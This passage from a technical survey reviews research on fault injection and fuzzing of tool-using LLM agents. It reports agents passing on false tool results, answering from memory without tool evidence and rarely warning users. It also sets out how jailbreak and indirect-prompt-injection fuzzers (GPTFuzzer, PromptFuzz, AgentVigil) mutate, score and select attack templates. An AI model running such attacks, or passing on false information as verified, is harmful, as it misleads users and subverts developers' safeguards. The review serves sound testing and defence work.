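2. From each they took up to 200 recent issues and pull requests (bug reports, feature requests and proposed changes to the code) and combined each one with its comments into a single thread.
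3. After removing duplicates, threads in other languages and problems with building the software, they had 57,240 threads.
4. GPT-4o labelled each thread with a type of failure and a persistence. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand to check the method, and the reported agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.93 for the type and 0.80 for the persistence).
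5. They counted the threads for each combination and divided by the total.

Of the 57,240 threads, 42,411 did not describe a failure. After excluding those and the threads with an uncertain label, 13,824 remained. Of these, 9,075 described a permanent explicit error, so that fault type has a weight of 9,075 / 13,824, or 65.6%. Permanent faults of all types make up 91.3% of the total, intermittent faults 8.0% and transient faults 0.75%.

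These are shares of reports, which can differ greatly from how often faults occur in use. A developer whose request times out once will probably just retry it, but one whose tool fails every time files an issue. That would explain why only 104 threads described a transient fault. A single thread may also represent one failed call or a million, and there is no record of how many calls succeeded, so issue reports can't show how often tools fail. Silent faults are probably underreported too, since people can report a wrong value only if they notice it.

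Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards persistent faults and call the result a stress profile. They defend it by citing a study of space mission software in which 61.4% of 520 faults were reliably reproducible. That share is still far below 91.3%, and the study covered bugs in code rather than failed calls to a service.

The treatment of intermittent faults has another problem. Iannillo and colleagues set the chance that an intermittent fault ends, d, at 0.3 per call. They then chose the chance that it fires, a, so that a / (a + d) would equal the intermittent share of all recurring reports of that type. For delays, with 51 intermittent reports and 157 permanent ones, this gives a = 0.3 × 51 / 157, or about 0.10. The formula assumes that a fault switches on and off, so an intermittent delay would be on about a quarter of the time. But in the released software, the delay fires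 on about 10% of the calls while it is in force. It is in force for 4.3 calls on average, so it usually doesn't fire at all. The formula is also questionable because a quarter of reported delays being intermittent doesn't mean that an intermittent delay is active a quarter of the time.

As a result, the experiment says almost nothing about temporary faults. Of the 1,905 faults that fired, nine were transient or intermittent.

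### The experiment

Iannillo and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They ran each in three agent frameworks: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and a planning loop from MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools. The 25 tasks came from MCP-Bench's task generator, and each used the tools of one server. They ran each combination of model, framework and task three times without the proxy, three times with the null control and three times with the fault profile, or 1,350 runs in total. GPT-4o-mini gave each completed run five separate grades, each out of ten, and they used the median.

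The average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 under the null control to 3.23 under the fault profile. The agents rarely crashed or ran out of time, and about 93% of the runs under the fault profile still ended with an answer, but the answers were much worse. No fault fired in 55 of these 450 runs, either because the agent never called a tool or because the run's intermittent fault stayed inactive. In the other 395 runs the average was 2.72, compared with 8.15 for the same combinations under the null control.

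The larger model showed no detectable advantage in resilience. Iannillo and colleagues divided the score of each run with faults by the matching score without faults, then compared this ratio between the two models. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a p-value of 0.96. This is weak evidence for the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so the larger model could plausibly retain 37 percentage points more of its normal score than the smaller one, or 39 fewer. The two models also scored nearly the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13 on completed runs), so the larger one was hardly more capable on these tasks. Both belong to one model family that is well behind the current frontier. The body of the paper limits the claim to these two models.

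The evidence that the framework matters is also weak. LangChain agents lost the least, and agents in the MCP-Bench loop lost a further 0.93 points (p = 0.048, uncorrected for multiple tests). But the MCP-Bench agents made many more tool calls and so encountered more faults: 8.6 per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for the Agents SDK.

Agents behaved differently after a failed call depending on the framework. In the MCP-Bench loop, the next call went to a different tool 68% of the time. With the other two frameworks, agents most often stopped using tools and wrote an answer.

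Some agents gave plausible answers without any evidence from tools. Iannillo and colleagues counted a run as tool bypass if the judge gave it at least 4 for fulfilling the task but less than 2 for appropriate use of tools. In one such run, the agent did a series of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilment and 1.2 for tool use. Tool bypass occurred in 27 of the 450 runs under the fault profile, but also in 21 with the null control and 16 without the proxy, so faults were not the main cause. In 17 of the 27 runs, the agent made no tool call, so no fault could have reached it.

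These answers make agents look more resilient than they are. Runs that scored below 2 for tool use earned 5% of all fulfilment points without faults and 16% with faults. If we give those runs no credit, the drop in fulfilment grows from 58% to 63%.

### When the task has become impossible

The 60% drop is hard to interpret because many of the tasks may have been impossible. A permanent fault in this experiment applies to every tool from the first call onwards, so in about two-thirds of the draws every tool returned an error for the entire run. An agent that switched tools got the same error. If the task was to fetch live data, the best response was to say that the tools were down.

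In a Google Maps task, the agent told the user that it could not query the search tool and offered to try a different approach. It scored zero on every measure. In another run, the agent had to find upcoming AI conferences. When its tool calls failed, it wrote in its reasoning that it "must rely on my knowledge" and answered from memory. The judge gave it 9.4 for task completion and 9.8 for appropriate use of tools. The adjustment for tool bypass can't correct this case, because it relies on the same judge to recognise that the answer had no support from tools.

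The size of the drop depended heavily on what the model already knew. Scores fell by 19% on the unit-conversion task and by 97% on a task about current trends in video games. The video-game task depends more on tools, so its larger drop doesn't mean that agents behaved worse on it.

The logs contain better evidence of misbehaviour. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model typically assumed that it had used the wrong parameters and tried again with a small variation, and it never recognised that the fault was permanent. In 38 runs the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one case 12 times. Repeating a call that keeps failing is a mistake whether or not the task can still succeed, so a test can count these repeats without needing a judge to assess the final answer.

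Another remedy is to decide in advance how an agent should respond to each fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a benchmark, Bench2Robust, in which the right response may be to retry, to switch to an equivalent tool or to recognise that the task can't be completed. An agent that reports the outage would pass such a test if no other tool could do the job.

A tester can also make sure the agent has a way to recover. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected a single fault into each run and let later calls proceed normally. He tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a travel booking service, and analysed 1,694 runs. The oracle compared the environment's final state with the state the same model had reached in a fault-free run.

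Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, which serves as the baseline. The rate was 59.6% with a timeout, 59.2% with a renamed parameter and 60.4% with a corrupted value, all within the normal variation between runs. Only a missing tool clearly made a difference, lowering the rate to 39.9%, and Kraishan notes that this is the only fault that a retry cannot undo. MCP-Injector used different tasks and measures, but these results suggest that much of the damage there came from how long the faults lasted.

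Comparing final states misses harm that doesn't change the environment, such as when an agent reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user. Kraishan therefore had a language model judge whether the agent had treated each faulty result as a problem. The agents did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be ordinary caution rather than detection.

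### Failures on some of the calls

In its experiments, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected faults into 17.5% of tool calls. The faults included timeouts, rate limits (refusals because the agent has sent too many requests), partial responses and stale data. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both long superseded, and had 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The oracle is code that inspects the final records. For a flight booking, it checks that the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name, so an agent gets no credit for falsely claiming success.

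Across 1,280 runs, the agents coped far better than those tested with MCP-Injector. In the runs that compared types of fault, 98.75% succeeded with only timeouts, 97.5% with only partial responses, 96.25% with a mixture of faults and 93.75% with only rate limits. Agents that simply alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of the 47 explicit errors they met, while agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52.

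The results are too close to support Gupta's conclusion that rate limits do the most damage. Each type of fault had only 80 runs, so the difference between success rates of 93.75% and 96.25% is two runs (75 successes versus 77).

The contrast between a 60% drop in one study and a drop of a few percentage points in another mainly shows that headline figures can mislead. The studies differ in their models, tasks and scoring, and in the chance that a second attempt will work. A figure for how well agents tolerate faults means little without knowing how often the faults occur and how persistent they are.

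### Drawing faults at random or choosing them

MCP-Injector chooses faults at random with the same weights in every run, regardless of earlier results, so it finds weaknesses inefficiently. Given those weights, about 295 of the 450 runs under the fault profile would draw a permanent explicit error, which soon stops being informative. Only about six would draw permanent character replacement, the closest equivalent to the slight corruption that did so much damage in ChaosLLM.

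Random draws also make it hard to check whether a fix has worked, because a second run may take a different path and meet different faults. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records the real responses in one run and replays them in the next, with one of 12 types of fault added, so the developer can change the agent and test it against the same fault. If the agent makes a call not in the recording, the tool answers it live. Of the five agents tested, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result.

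*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a limited form of search. A language model rewrites tool responses in five ways: as failures, incomplete data, false information, misleading content or irrelevant padding. The search adjusts the instructions given to this model. A new version counts as better if it lowers the score of a single reference agent further and the task remains solvable. Once the search ends, the researchers freeze the instructions and use them to test all 24 models.

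Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%, counting both noise in users' requests and noise in tool responses. Tool noise was more harmful. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, it lowered the typical model's score by about a third. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.61 with tool noise and to 0.72 with user noise. The most harmful kind of tool noise was a call that failed outright.

Requiring tasks to stay solvable is meant to prevent the problem that affects MCP-Injector. But Wang and colleagues attribute the harm from tool noise to a "complete loss of reasoning evidence" that an agent cannot reconstruct by thinking. If the evidence is gone, it is unclear how the task can still be solvable.

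It is also unclear how much the search contributed. On τ²-bench with tool noise, o3 fell from 0.70 to 0.57, the smallest proportional loss of any model in the results, even though o3 is the suggested reference agent and the noise should therefore be especially bad for it. o3 may be unusually robust, or the optimised instructions may have been little better than ordinary ones. Testing the same models with unoptimised instructions would help to settle this.

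## Plausible but false records: SSCBench

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a flight to a later day. The airline's tool returns a success message, but the change never reaches the reservation. An agent that tells the traveller the flight has moved is wrong, but not necessarily at fault, since a success message is normally good evidence. We can blame the agent only if it had evidence against the message or should have looked for some. We therefore can't separate poor judgement from bad luck just by counting how often agents pass on false information, as in the 24 silently wrong answers in 45 runs when ChaosLLM made values slightly wrong.

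*SSCBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, tries to distinguish agents that ignore evidence from agents that haven't seen it yet by recording when the evidence reached the agent. It builds on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a user and reads and edits airline or shop records. One fault it tests is a lost flight change. In one run with this fault, the agent tells the user that the flight has changed and only afterwards reads the reservation, which still shows the old flight. In another run, the agent reads the unchanged reservation first and makes the same false claim anyway, ignoring evidence it already had.

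### Evidence before use, after use or never

To apply this distinction to any run, a tester needs exact definitions of evidence and use. An observation is valid counterevidence to a false statement if it meets five conditions:

- Its source is at least as authoritative as the response that contained the falsehood.
- It concerns the same entity, such as the same reservation.
- It concerns the same state or request. If another edit has changed the reservation in the meantime, reading it no longer shows whether the first edit worked.
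- The fault has not altered it to agree with the falsehood.
- Together with what the agent knows about the task and the tools, it is enough to contradict the falsehood.

The agent's own statements don't count, and neither does anything that only the tester can see. Sometimes it takes several observations to refute a record. Suppose an order record wrongly lists a black lamp, and the product page shows that variant 12 is white. The page refutes the order record only once the agent knows that the customer ordered variant 12.

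After a fault, the first use of a fact is the first message or tool call whose content depends on that fact. A call that looks the fact up is not a use. Correct uses count as well as mistaken ones, so a run in which the agent resists the fault also has a first use. The agent adopts the fault if, in at least one use, it treats the false value, or something derived from it, as true.

Let *e* be the step at which the last necessary piece of counterevidence arrives, and *u* the step of the first use. There are three possibilities:

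- *e* < *u*: the agent had the evidence before it used the fact.
- *u* < *e* < ∞: the evidence arrived too late to prevent the first use.
- *e* = ∞: the evidence never arrived during the run.

The researchers included a case in the benchmark only if they could find at least one continuation in which *e* < *u*, using the agent's ordinary tools and permissions. This excludes the hopeless tasks that made MCP-Injector's results hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that a sensible agent would have taken that route. Reading a record back after every edit requires an extra call, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a lost edit would harm the user.

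### Four faults and 1,191 runs

The benchmark has four mutation operators. Three change a value that the agent reads, and the fourth blocks an edit.

| Operator | False information | What contradicts it | Where the agent can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return date | An earlier date for the return flight | The outbound flight, because a round trip can't end before it begins | In the same response |
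| Payment type | The wrong category of payment method | The payment identifier, if the agent knows which category it belongs to | In the same response |
| Item option | A different option for an ordered item | The product record, matched to that item | In another record |
| Suppressed write | A success message for an edit that did not happen | The unchanged reservation | In a later read |

The researchers screened candidates in a fixed order until they had 30 cases for each operator, or 120 in total. They tested five model configurations: DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An agent faced a fault only after it had solved the same task without one. The first three models had up to three attempts at each case and the other two had one, which gave 1,191 runs. The main results use only the first attempt and leave out some control cases.

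| Operator | Runs that adopted the fault | Runs with evidence before first use |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | 149 of 149 | 149 |
| Payment type | 89 of 150 (59%) | 150 |
| Item option | 47 of 58 (81%) | 25 |
| Suppressed write | 101 of 141 (72%) | 57 |

The return dates are the clearest case of poor judgement. Every agent used the return date even though the record showed the return flight leaving before the outbound one. But because every run failed, this operator can't be used to compare how careful the agents are.

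For item options, agents adopted the fault in 15 of 25 runs when the evidence came before first use and in 32 of 33 when it came later. The comparison is only suggestive, because agents chose what to look up, and those that looked early may have been more careful in other ways.

The 72% for suppressed writes conceals very different behaviour. The counts below, converted from the percentages that the researchers give for each model, show when the evidence arrived:

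| Model | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All runs | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that adopted the fault | 17 | 27 | 57 |

In 84 runs, the agent never checked the reservation or checked it only after replying to the user, and in all of them it repeated the false success message. It did so in only 17 (30%) of the 57 runs where it had already seen that the reservation was unchanged. At least 13 of those 17 runs used DeepSeek Flash, since GPT-5.6 Terra accounts for two, GPT-5.6 Luna for one and Claude Sonnet 5 for at most one. So the evidence that agents ignore a contradiction they have seen comes mostly from one model. Failing to check before replying was the more common problem.

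Whether the agents checked depended heavily on the interface. In 115 matched runs on all the models except GPT-5.6 Terra, the researchers removed a cue to re-read the reservation. Without the cue, the agent re-read it in 18 runs, down from 61, and never did so before using the fact, down from 54 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna had always checked first with the cue in place. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. A developer can change how careful an agent appears by editing the text around a tool, and a tester who omits that text will measure different behavior.

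A separate experiment supports the idea that the contradiction itself protects agents. When the researchers changed the authoritative record to agree with the falsehood, agents adopted suppressed writes in all 56 pairs, up from 47, and item options in all 25, up from 22.

An agent did not always see the evidence at the same point when it repeated a case. Among the models with repeated attempts, 11 of 89 case-model combinations changed timing condition between attempts. A tester therefore has to determine the condition from each run instead of assigning it once per case.

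Late evidence can still help. In 26 of the 27 suppressed-write runs where the evidence arrived after the first use, the agent had stopped endorsing the falsehood by the end. But of the 17 agents that made the false claim despite already having the evidence, 14 were still making it at the end. Correcting the claim also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as booking the wrong hotel.

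### The model's own knowledge as evidence

*SSCBench* counts only evidence that arrives through messages and tools. But a model sometimes knows, or can work out, that a tool is wrong. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this, using 300 short arithmetic problems and a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below the best result without a calculator, and the five models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

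A short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. Both models are obsolete, but the experiment suggests that some of their failures occurred because they did not account for the possibility that the tool might be broken.

Yang, Song and colleagues ran a broader version with 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026). They corrupted the output of a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent (a second language model that summarises documents for the first). They measured how often the false content reached the final answer (the adoption rate), and how often it did so on questions the model could answer without the tool (the override rate). They counted a model as able to answer a question if at least two of its three attempts without the tool were right.

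The average adoption rate for plausible falsehoods was 68.0% for search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for code. The override rates were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. Agents adopted less plausible search results less often, at 36.9% for invented names or absurd values and 12.6% for answers to unrelated questions. One such result gave "11" as the German chancellor. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted roughly half of the plausible falsehoods, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%.

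Some of this trust is reasonable, because a model's memory of who holds an office may be out of date, so it should often prefer a search result. Checking again won't help if further searches return the same falsehood, as the design implies. But outdated memory doesn't justify trusting search over facts that never change, and the override rate for search on those facts was still above one half. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results.

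The models' acceptance of false code output is harder to excuse, because the correct result of a calculation does not change over time. Yang and colleagues scaled every number that the program printed, so an agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew. Across six models, the adoption rate for the same wrong numbers was 40.2% when they came from a tool call and 1.8% when the user supplied them. The two conditions also differed in which tools the agent could use, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap.

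Agents often noticed a conflict but passed on the false value anyway. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the runs where they adopted a false result from code, and mentioned the correct value in 73% and 64%. But across the search and code runs where agents adopted a falsehood, only 4.2% of final answers warned the user. Telling agents to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, averaged over the same six models. The instruction probably helped less for search because repeated searches returned more of the same falsehood.

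Agents seem to cope with a false tool output much better when their other tools are accurate. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on questions that require facts from several pages, replaced one tool output on which the answer depended, and let the agent continue with accurate tools. Across 3,175 altered runs on three models, the agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of those judged, usually without mentioning that anything had gone wrong. The tasks and models differ from those of Yang and colleagues, so we can't compare the two rates directly, but the contrast is what we would expect if access to contrary evidence matters.

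### How well automated judges recognise adoption

People can read a few hundred runs, but fuzzing requires a verdict on every run. *SSCBench* therefore tested how well automated methods could replace human readers. Three reviewers labelled 120 runs that contained a fault, and a fourth settled their disagreements. Agents had adopted the fault in 88 runs and resisted it in 32. Another 40 runs had no fault.

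The automated methods ranged from simple rules to language models. Two versions used AgentRx, a published tool for diagnosing failures in agent runs. The denominators vary because some methods returned no verdict on some runs.

| Method | Adopting runs found | Resisting runs wrongly flagged | Fault-free runs wrongly flagged | Exact step of first error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | 0% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 40 | 0% |
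| Language model with the run, tool schemas and policy | 56% | 15 of 22 | 3 of 39 | 34% |
| The same, with a description of the fault and what would refute it | 83% | 16 of 20 | 5 of 32 | 49% |
| AgentRx, original interface (item options only) | 100% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 43% |
| AgentRx, adapted to the benchmark | 82% | 16 of 30 | 8 of 39 | 51% |
| Step attribution | No verdict | – | – | 47% |
| Rules learned from correct database states | 84% | 29 of 32 | 0 of 40 | 0% |

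The schema check found nothing because every false value had a valid form. Across all 120 runs, the informed language model and the adapted AgentRx both had an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged runs that are real failures, and recall, the share of real failures that the method flags.) A program that always answers "adopted" would have a higher F1 of 2 × 88 / (88 + 120), or 0.85, because it would find all 88 adopting runs and wrongly flag only the other 32.

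These methods mostly detect whether a fault is present, not whether the agent fell for it. The informed language model flagged 80% of the resisting runs on which it gave a verdict, nearly the same as its detection rate for adopting runs. The learned rules raised no alarms on fault-free runs but flagged 29 of the 32 runs in which an agent encountered a fault and handled it correctly.

The adapted AgentRx also depended on the evidence in the run. It found 93% of adopting runs when counterevidence appeared before first use and 90% when it appeared afterwards, but only 9% when there was none. This makes sense because the judge reads the same messages as the agent, so without counterevidence it also has nothing that contradicts a success message.

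### What a poor judge does to a fuzzer

A fuzzer that uses a judge's verdict as feedback keeps the altered responses that the judge marks as successful. Suppose it tries 1,000 altered responses and 50 of them mislead the agent. At the rates in the table, the informed language model would flag about 42 of those 50, but also 80% of the other 950, or 760 responses. Only about 5% of the responses kept as seeds would mislead the agent, which is the share we would get by keeping responses at random. With the adapted AgentRx, the share would be about 7%. These figures are rough because the false-alarm rates come from only 20 and 30 runs, but the problem would remain even if the true rates were considerably lower.

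The judge's precision was 81% in the experiment, where nearly three-quarters of the runs were real failures. That precision would not carry over to a search for rare failures, where most candidates are harmless and false alarms soon outnumber the real failures found.

The errors also accumulate. The fuzzer mutates each false seed and passes the results to the same judge, so it may come to produce responses that look suspicious to the judge instead of ones that mislead the agent. Repeating each run reduces random variation but not a consistent bias in the judge. The fuzzer would also discard most faults that no evidence contradicts, including the suppressed writes that agents repeated every time. If it used the judge's estimate of the first error to decide which response to alter next, it would choose the wrong step about half the time.

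A tester who plants a false value knows what to look for, but text matching alone can't show whether the agent adopted it, since the agent may mention the value only to check it, or use something calculated from it. *SSCBench* first extracted every later reference to the affected fact, then classified each one using a written description of that fault. Its automatic labels agreed with the human verdict on adoption in 111 of 120 runs. A fuzzer could do something similar if each mutation operator recorded the true value, the false one and the observations that would refute the false one.

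Task success is a poor substitute for such a check. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports tests of a detector on faults transcribed from real production incidents. Corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed their task. The detector found 25 of 30 faults in structured values, but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible strings.

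### Changing one thing at a time

A good oracle can show that an agent used a false value, but the agent might have failed the task anyway, so the tester also needs a run without the fault.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran the same model on the same task twice. In one run, he changed an argument of the agent's first tool call after the model wrote the call but before the tool ran. If the agent asked about London, for example, the tool might look up Manchester. The fault is in the call, but the effect is similar to that of a faulty response, because the agent receives genuine data about the wrong thing with no error message. The oracle was a program that checked the tools called, their arguments, the resulting records and the values in the answer against a simulator that could reproduce the correct response.

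Across 1,085 pairs on seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the altered runs. Only the altered run failed in 286 pairs and only the clean run in 47, for a net effect of (286 − 47) / 1,085, or 22.0 percentage points. Without the clean runs, a tester might have attributed the entire 74.5% to the fault.

The program counts a run as wrong if the agent never repeats the call with the correct argument, which could make the fault look harmful even when the answer was fine. This rule seems to have had little effect on the results. The missing repeat call was the first failure found in 157 of the 286 pairs, but in 135 of those the answer also contained values that the correct response did not support.

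The result depended heavily on the choice of judge. On the same pairs, the estimated effect was only 2.5 points with a majority vote of three language models, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. With a crude text-matching rule it was −3.2 points, which would mean the fault had helped. Both methods compared the answer with reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task without giving the right temperature. The language models marked most answers wrong whether or not there was a fault, while text matching could accept an answer about the wrong city because it shared words with the reference. Earlier versions of the paper relied on such judges, and Gurram withdrew several claims made in those versions, including an estimate that errors spread with a probability of about 0.62.

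A small effect can also mean that the fault never reached the agent. The increase for Gemini 2.0 Flash was only 0.6 points, but the model ran no tools in 165 of its 175 altered runs. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the program around the model accepted the answer without running the call. All seven models are old, and the program did not show them the tools' parameter schemas, so 22 points is not a good estimate for current agents.

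Pairing controls for the difficulty of the task, but the tools may still return different data in the two runs. AgentCheck, by Mazumder and Lia, removes this difference by replaying recorded responses. It stores each response under the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call, so it can change one response and keep the other recorded ones constant. When the developers repeated 36 scenarios with the same stored responses, every verdict was the same.

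Silent faults were again the hardest. Averaged over the five agents, the pass rate was between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 for timeouts, API errors, permission errors and renamed fields, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for stale data, contradictory sources, answers to the wrong question and empty results. In one scenario, a tool returned India's 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion when asked for the current population. Three agents reported it as current, although the response included the year. The other two gave about 1.43 billion for 2024.

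Replaying the same fault also shows which repairs work. For the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. For stale data, the rate stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 with every repair that Mazumder and Lia tried, since a second call returns the same old figure. Each fault had only ten scenarios, so small differences mean little.

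Replay controls variation in the tools but not in the model. It is also a poor way to test the lost flight change, because the clean run did change the reservation. If the agent checked the reservation in the second run, both the recording and the live tool that answers unrecorded calls would show the new flight, and the success message would look true. To test a suppressed edit, the tester has to stop the edit from reaching the database, as the *SSCBench* researchers did.

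## Search guided by success rates: AgentVigil

AgentVigil, a fuzzer for indirect prompt injection, checks after each run whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. This check is both its oracle and the basis of its feedback signal.

In *AGENTVIGIL*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can't see inside the agent or change the user's request. The attacker can only edit some of the text the agent retrieves, such as a calendar entry, and learns afterwards whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. In one demonstration, a user asks a shopping agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who mention its fingerprint resistance. The attacker posts a review from an ordinary customer account, and the attack succeeds if the agent visits a web address the attacker chose.

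A single yes-or-no result gives the fuzzer little information to guide its search. Unlike AFL, it can't detect partial progress, because an agent that ignores the review and an agent that nearly follows it both count as failures. Results also vary between runs. If one injection works in 5% of runs and another never works, a single run of each will give the same result 95% of the time. Until an injection works, the fuzzer has no data for ranking them, so it searches at random.

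AgentVigil avoids this problem by testing each injection on many tasks. Each injection is a template with blanks for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the same wording can be reused. Together, the yes-or-no results give a success rate, which can rise gradually. This idea came from earlier work on models without tools.

### From jailbreaks to agents

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted AFL's loop to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. It started from 77 human-written templates, each with a blank for a question. In each round, GPTFuzzer chose a template, had ChatGPT rewrite it, inserted each of 100 questions into the new version and sent the resulting prompts to the target model. A small classifier, which agreed with human labels 96% of the time, identified the successful jailbreaks.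 GPTFuzzer kept the new template if it worked for at least one question and scored it by the share of questions it worked for.

GPTFuzzer has five mutation operators, all carried out by a language model, and AgentVigil uses the same five:

- **Shorten:** condense the seed.
- **Expand:** add more context to it.
- **Rephrase:** reword it without changing the meaning.
- **Crossover:** combine two seeds into one.
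- **Generate similar:** write a new seed in the same style but with different content.

The operators worked better together than alone. With all five, GPTFuzzer's best template against Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 60% of the questions. With only one, the figure was 47% for crossover, 39% for expanding, 37% for generating, 32% for rephrasing and 23% for shortening.

Yu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the next seed. The best template reached 37% when GPTFuzzer chose seeds at random, 29% when it took them in turn, and 55% with a rule called UCB, which favours seeds that have scored well or rarely been tried. Their own method, which reached 60%, adds a tree in which each seed sits below the seed it came from. GPTFuzzer starts at the top and repeatedly takes the most promising branch. It sometimes stops partway down so that it can also choose older seeds, and it gives smaller rewards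 to long chains of rewrites so that one seed's descendants don't dominate the search. Most of the improvement came from using the scores, and the tree added five percentage points.

GPTFuzzer did not depend much on good starting templates. The best of the 77 templates worked on 20% of the 100 questions. When Yu and colleagues started only from templates that had failed on every question, the search still found one that worked on 53%. But it had a budget of 50,000 queries, enough to try about 500 new templates on every question.

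The next step was prompt injection, though still against a single model without tools. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on data from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to protect an account and try to break into other players' accounts. It first applies every operator to each of 80 starting seeds and tests the results on 50 practice defences. It keeps the best 50 seeds, uses the more successful operators more often, and saves good rewrites as examples for the model that writes them. It then searches against 150 other defences. To save queries, it drops any candidate that can no longer reach half of the best success rate so far.

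When the task was to make the model output a set phrase, the best prompt from PromptFuzz beat 75% of the defences, compared with 53% for an adapted version of GPTFuzzer and 18% for the best starting seed. Removing the ranking of starting seeds lowered PromptFuzz's figure to 41%, as did removing the rule for dropping weak candidates. This is lower than the result for the adapted GPTFuzzer, which has neither feature, so it isn't clear how much each feature contributes. In a second task, extracting a secret code, removing either feature lowered the result by only four to six percentage points.

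Some of the most effective prompts had ancestors with very low success rates, which suggests that a fuzzer shouldn't discard weak seeds too early.

### How AgentVigil scores and selects seeds

AgentVigil starts with templates from research papers, online sources and its developers' own ideas, and tests them on a set of tasks. Each task pairs something the user wants with something the attacker wants. The fuzzer then repeats four steps:

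1. Choose an operator at random, and select the highest-ranked seed, or the top two for a crossover.
2. Have a small language model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) apply the operator.
3. Run the agent with the new injection on a sample of the tasks, and check each time whether it did what the attacker wanted.
4. Score the new seed and add it to the pool.

AFL discards an input that reaches nothing new, but AgentVigil keeps every seed and uses the score only to decide which to build on next. The score is:

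score = s/n + λ × b/n

Here n is the number of tasks on which AgentVigil tried the seed, and s is the number on which the attack succeeded. The bonus depends on b, the number of successes on tasks that no earlier seed had solved in the same run, and λ sets its weight. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a seed succeeds on 12 of 30 tasks, including three that no earlier seed had solved. Its score is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. A seed that succeeds on 13 of the 30 tasks, all of them already solved by earlier seeds, scores 0.43, so AgentVigil ranks it lower.

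The bonus favors seeds that solve new tasks, much as AFL favors inputs that reach new branches. Wang and colleagues call it a coverage bonus, but coverage here means the share of tasks that at least one seed has solved, not which code ran or what the agent did along the way. The bonus also depends on the order of testing. Seeds tested early can earn large bonuses because most tasks are still unsolved, and AgentVigil does not recalculate their scores later.

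If AgentVigil always chose the seed with the highest score, it might keep rewriting one template and never find out whether another had more potential. Statisticians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. AgentVigil adapts a standard solution called UCB1 (the name stands for "upper confidence bound"), and chooses the seed with the highest value of:

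UCB = score + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (v + ε))

The visit count v goes up by one whenever AgentVigil adds a seed descended from this one. N is the total number of visits to all seeds, c sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited seeds, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Here is an example with three invented seeds, unrelated to one another. They have 20 visits in total, and c is 0.5.

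| Seed | Score | Visits | Exploration term | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.50 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.35 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

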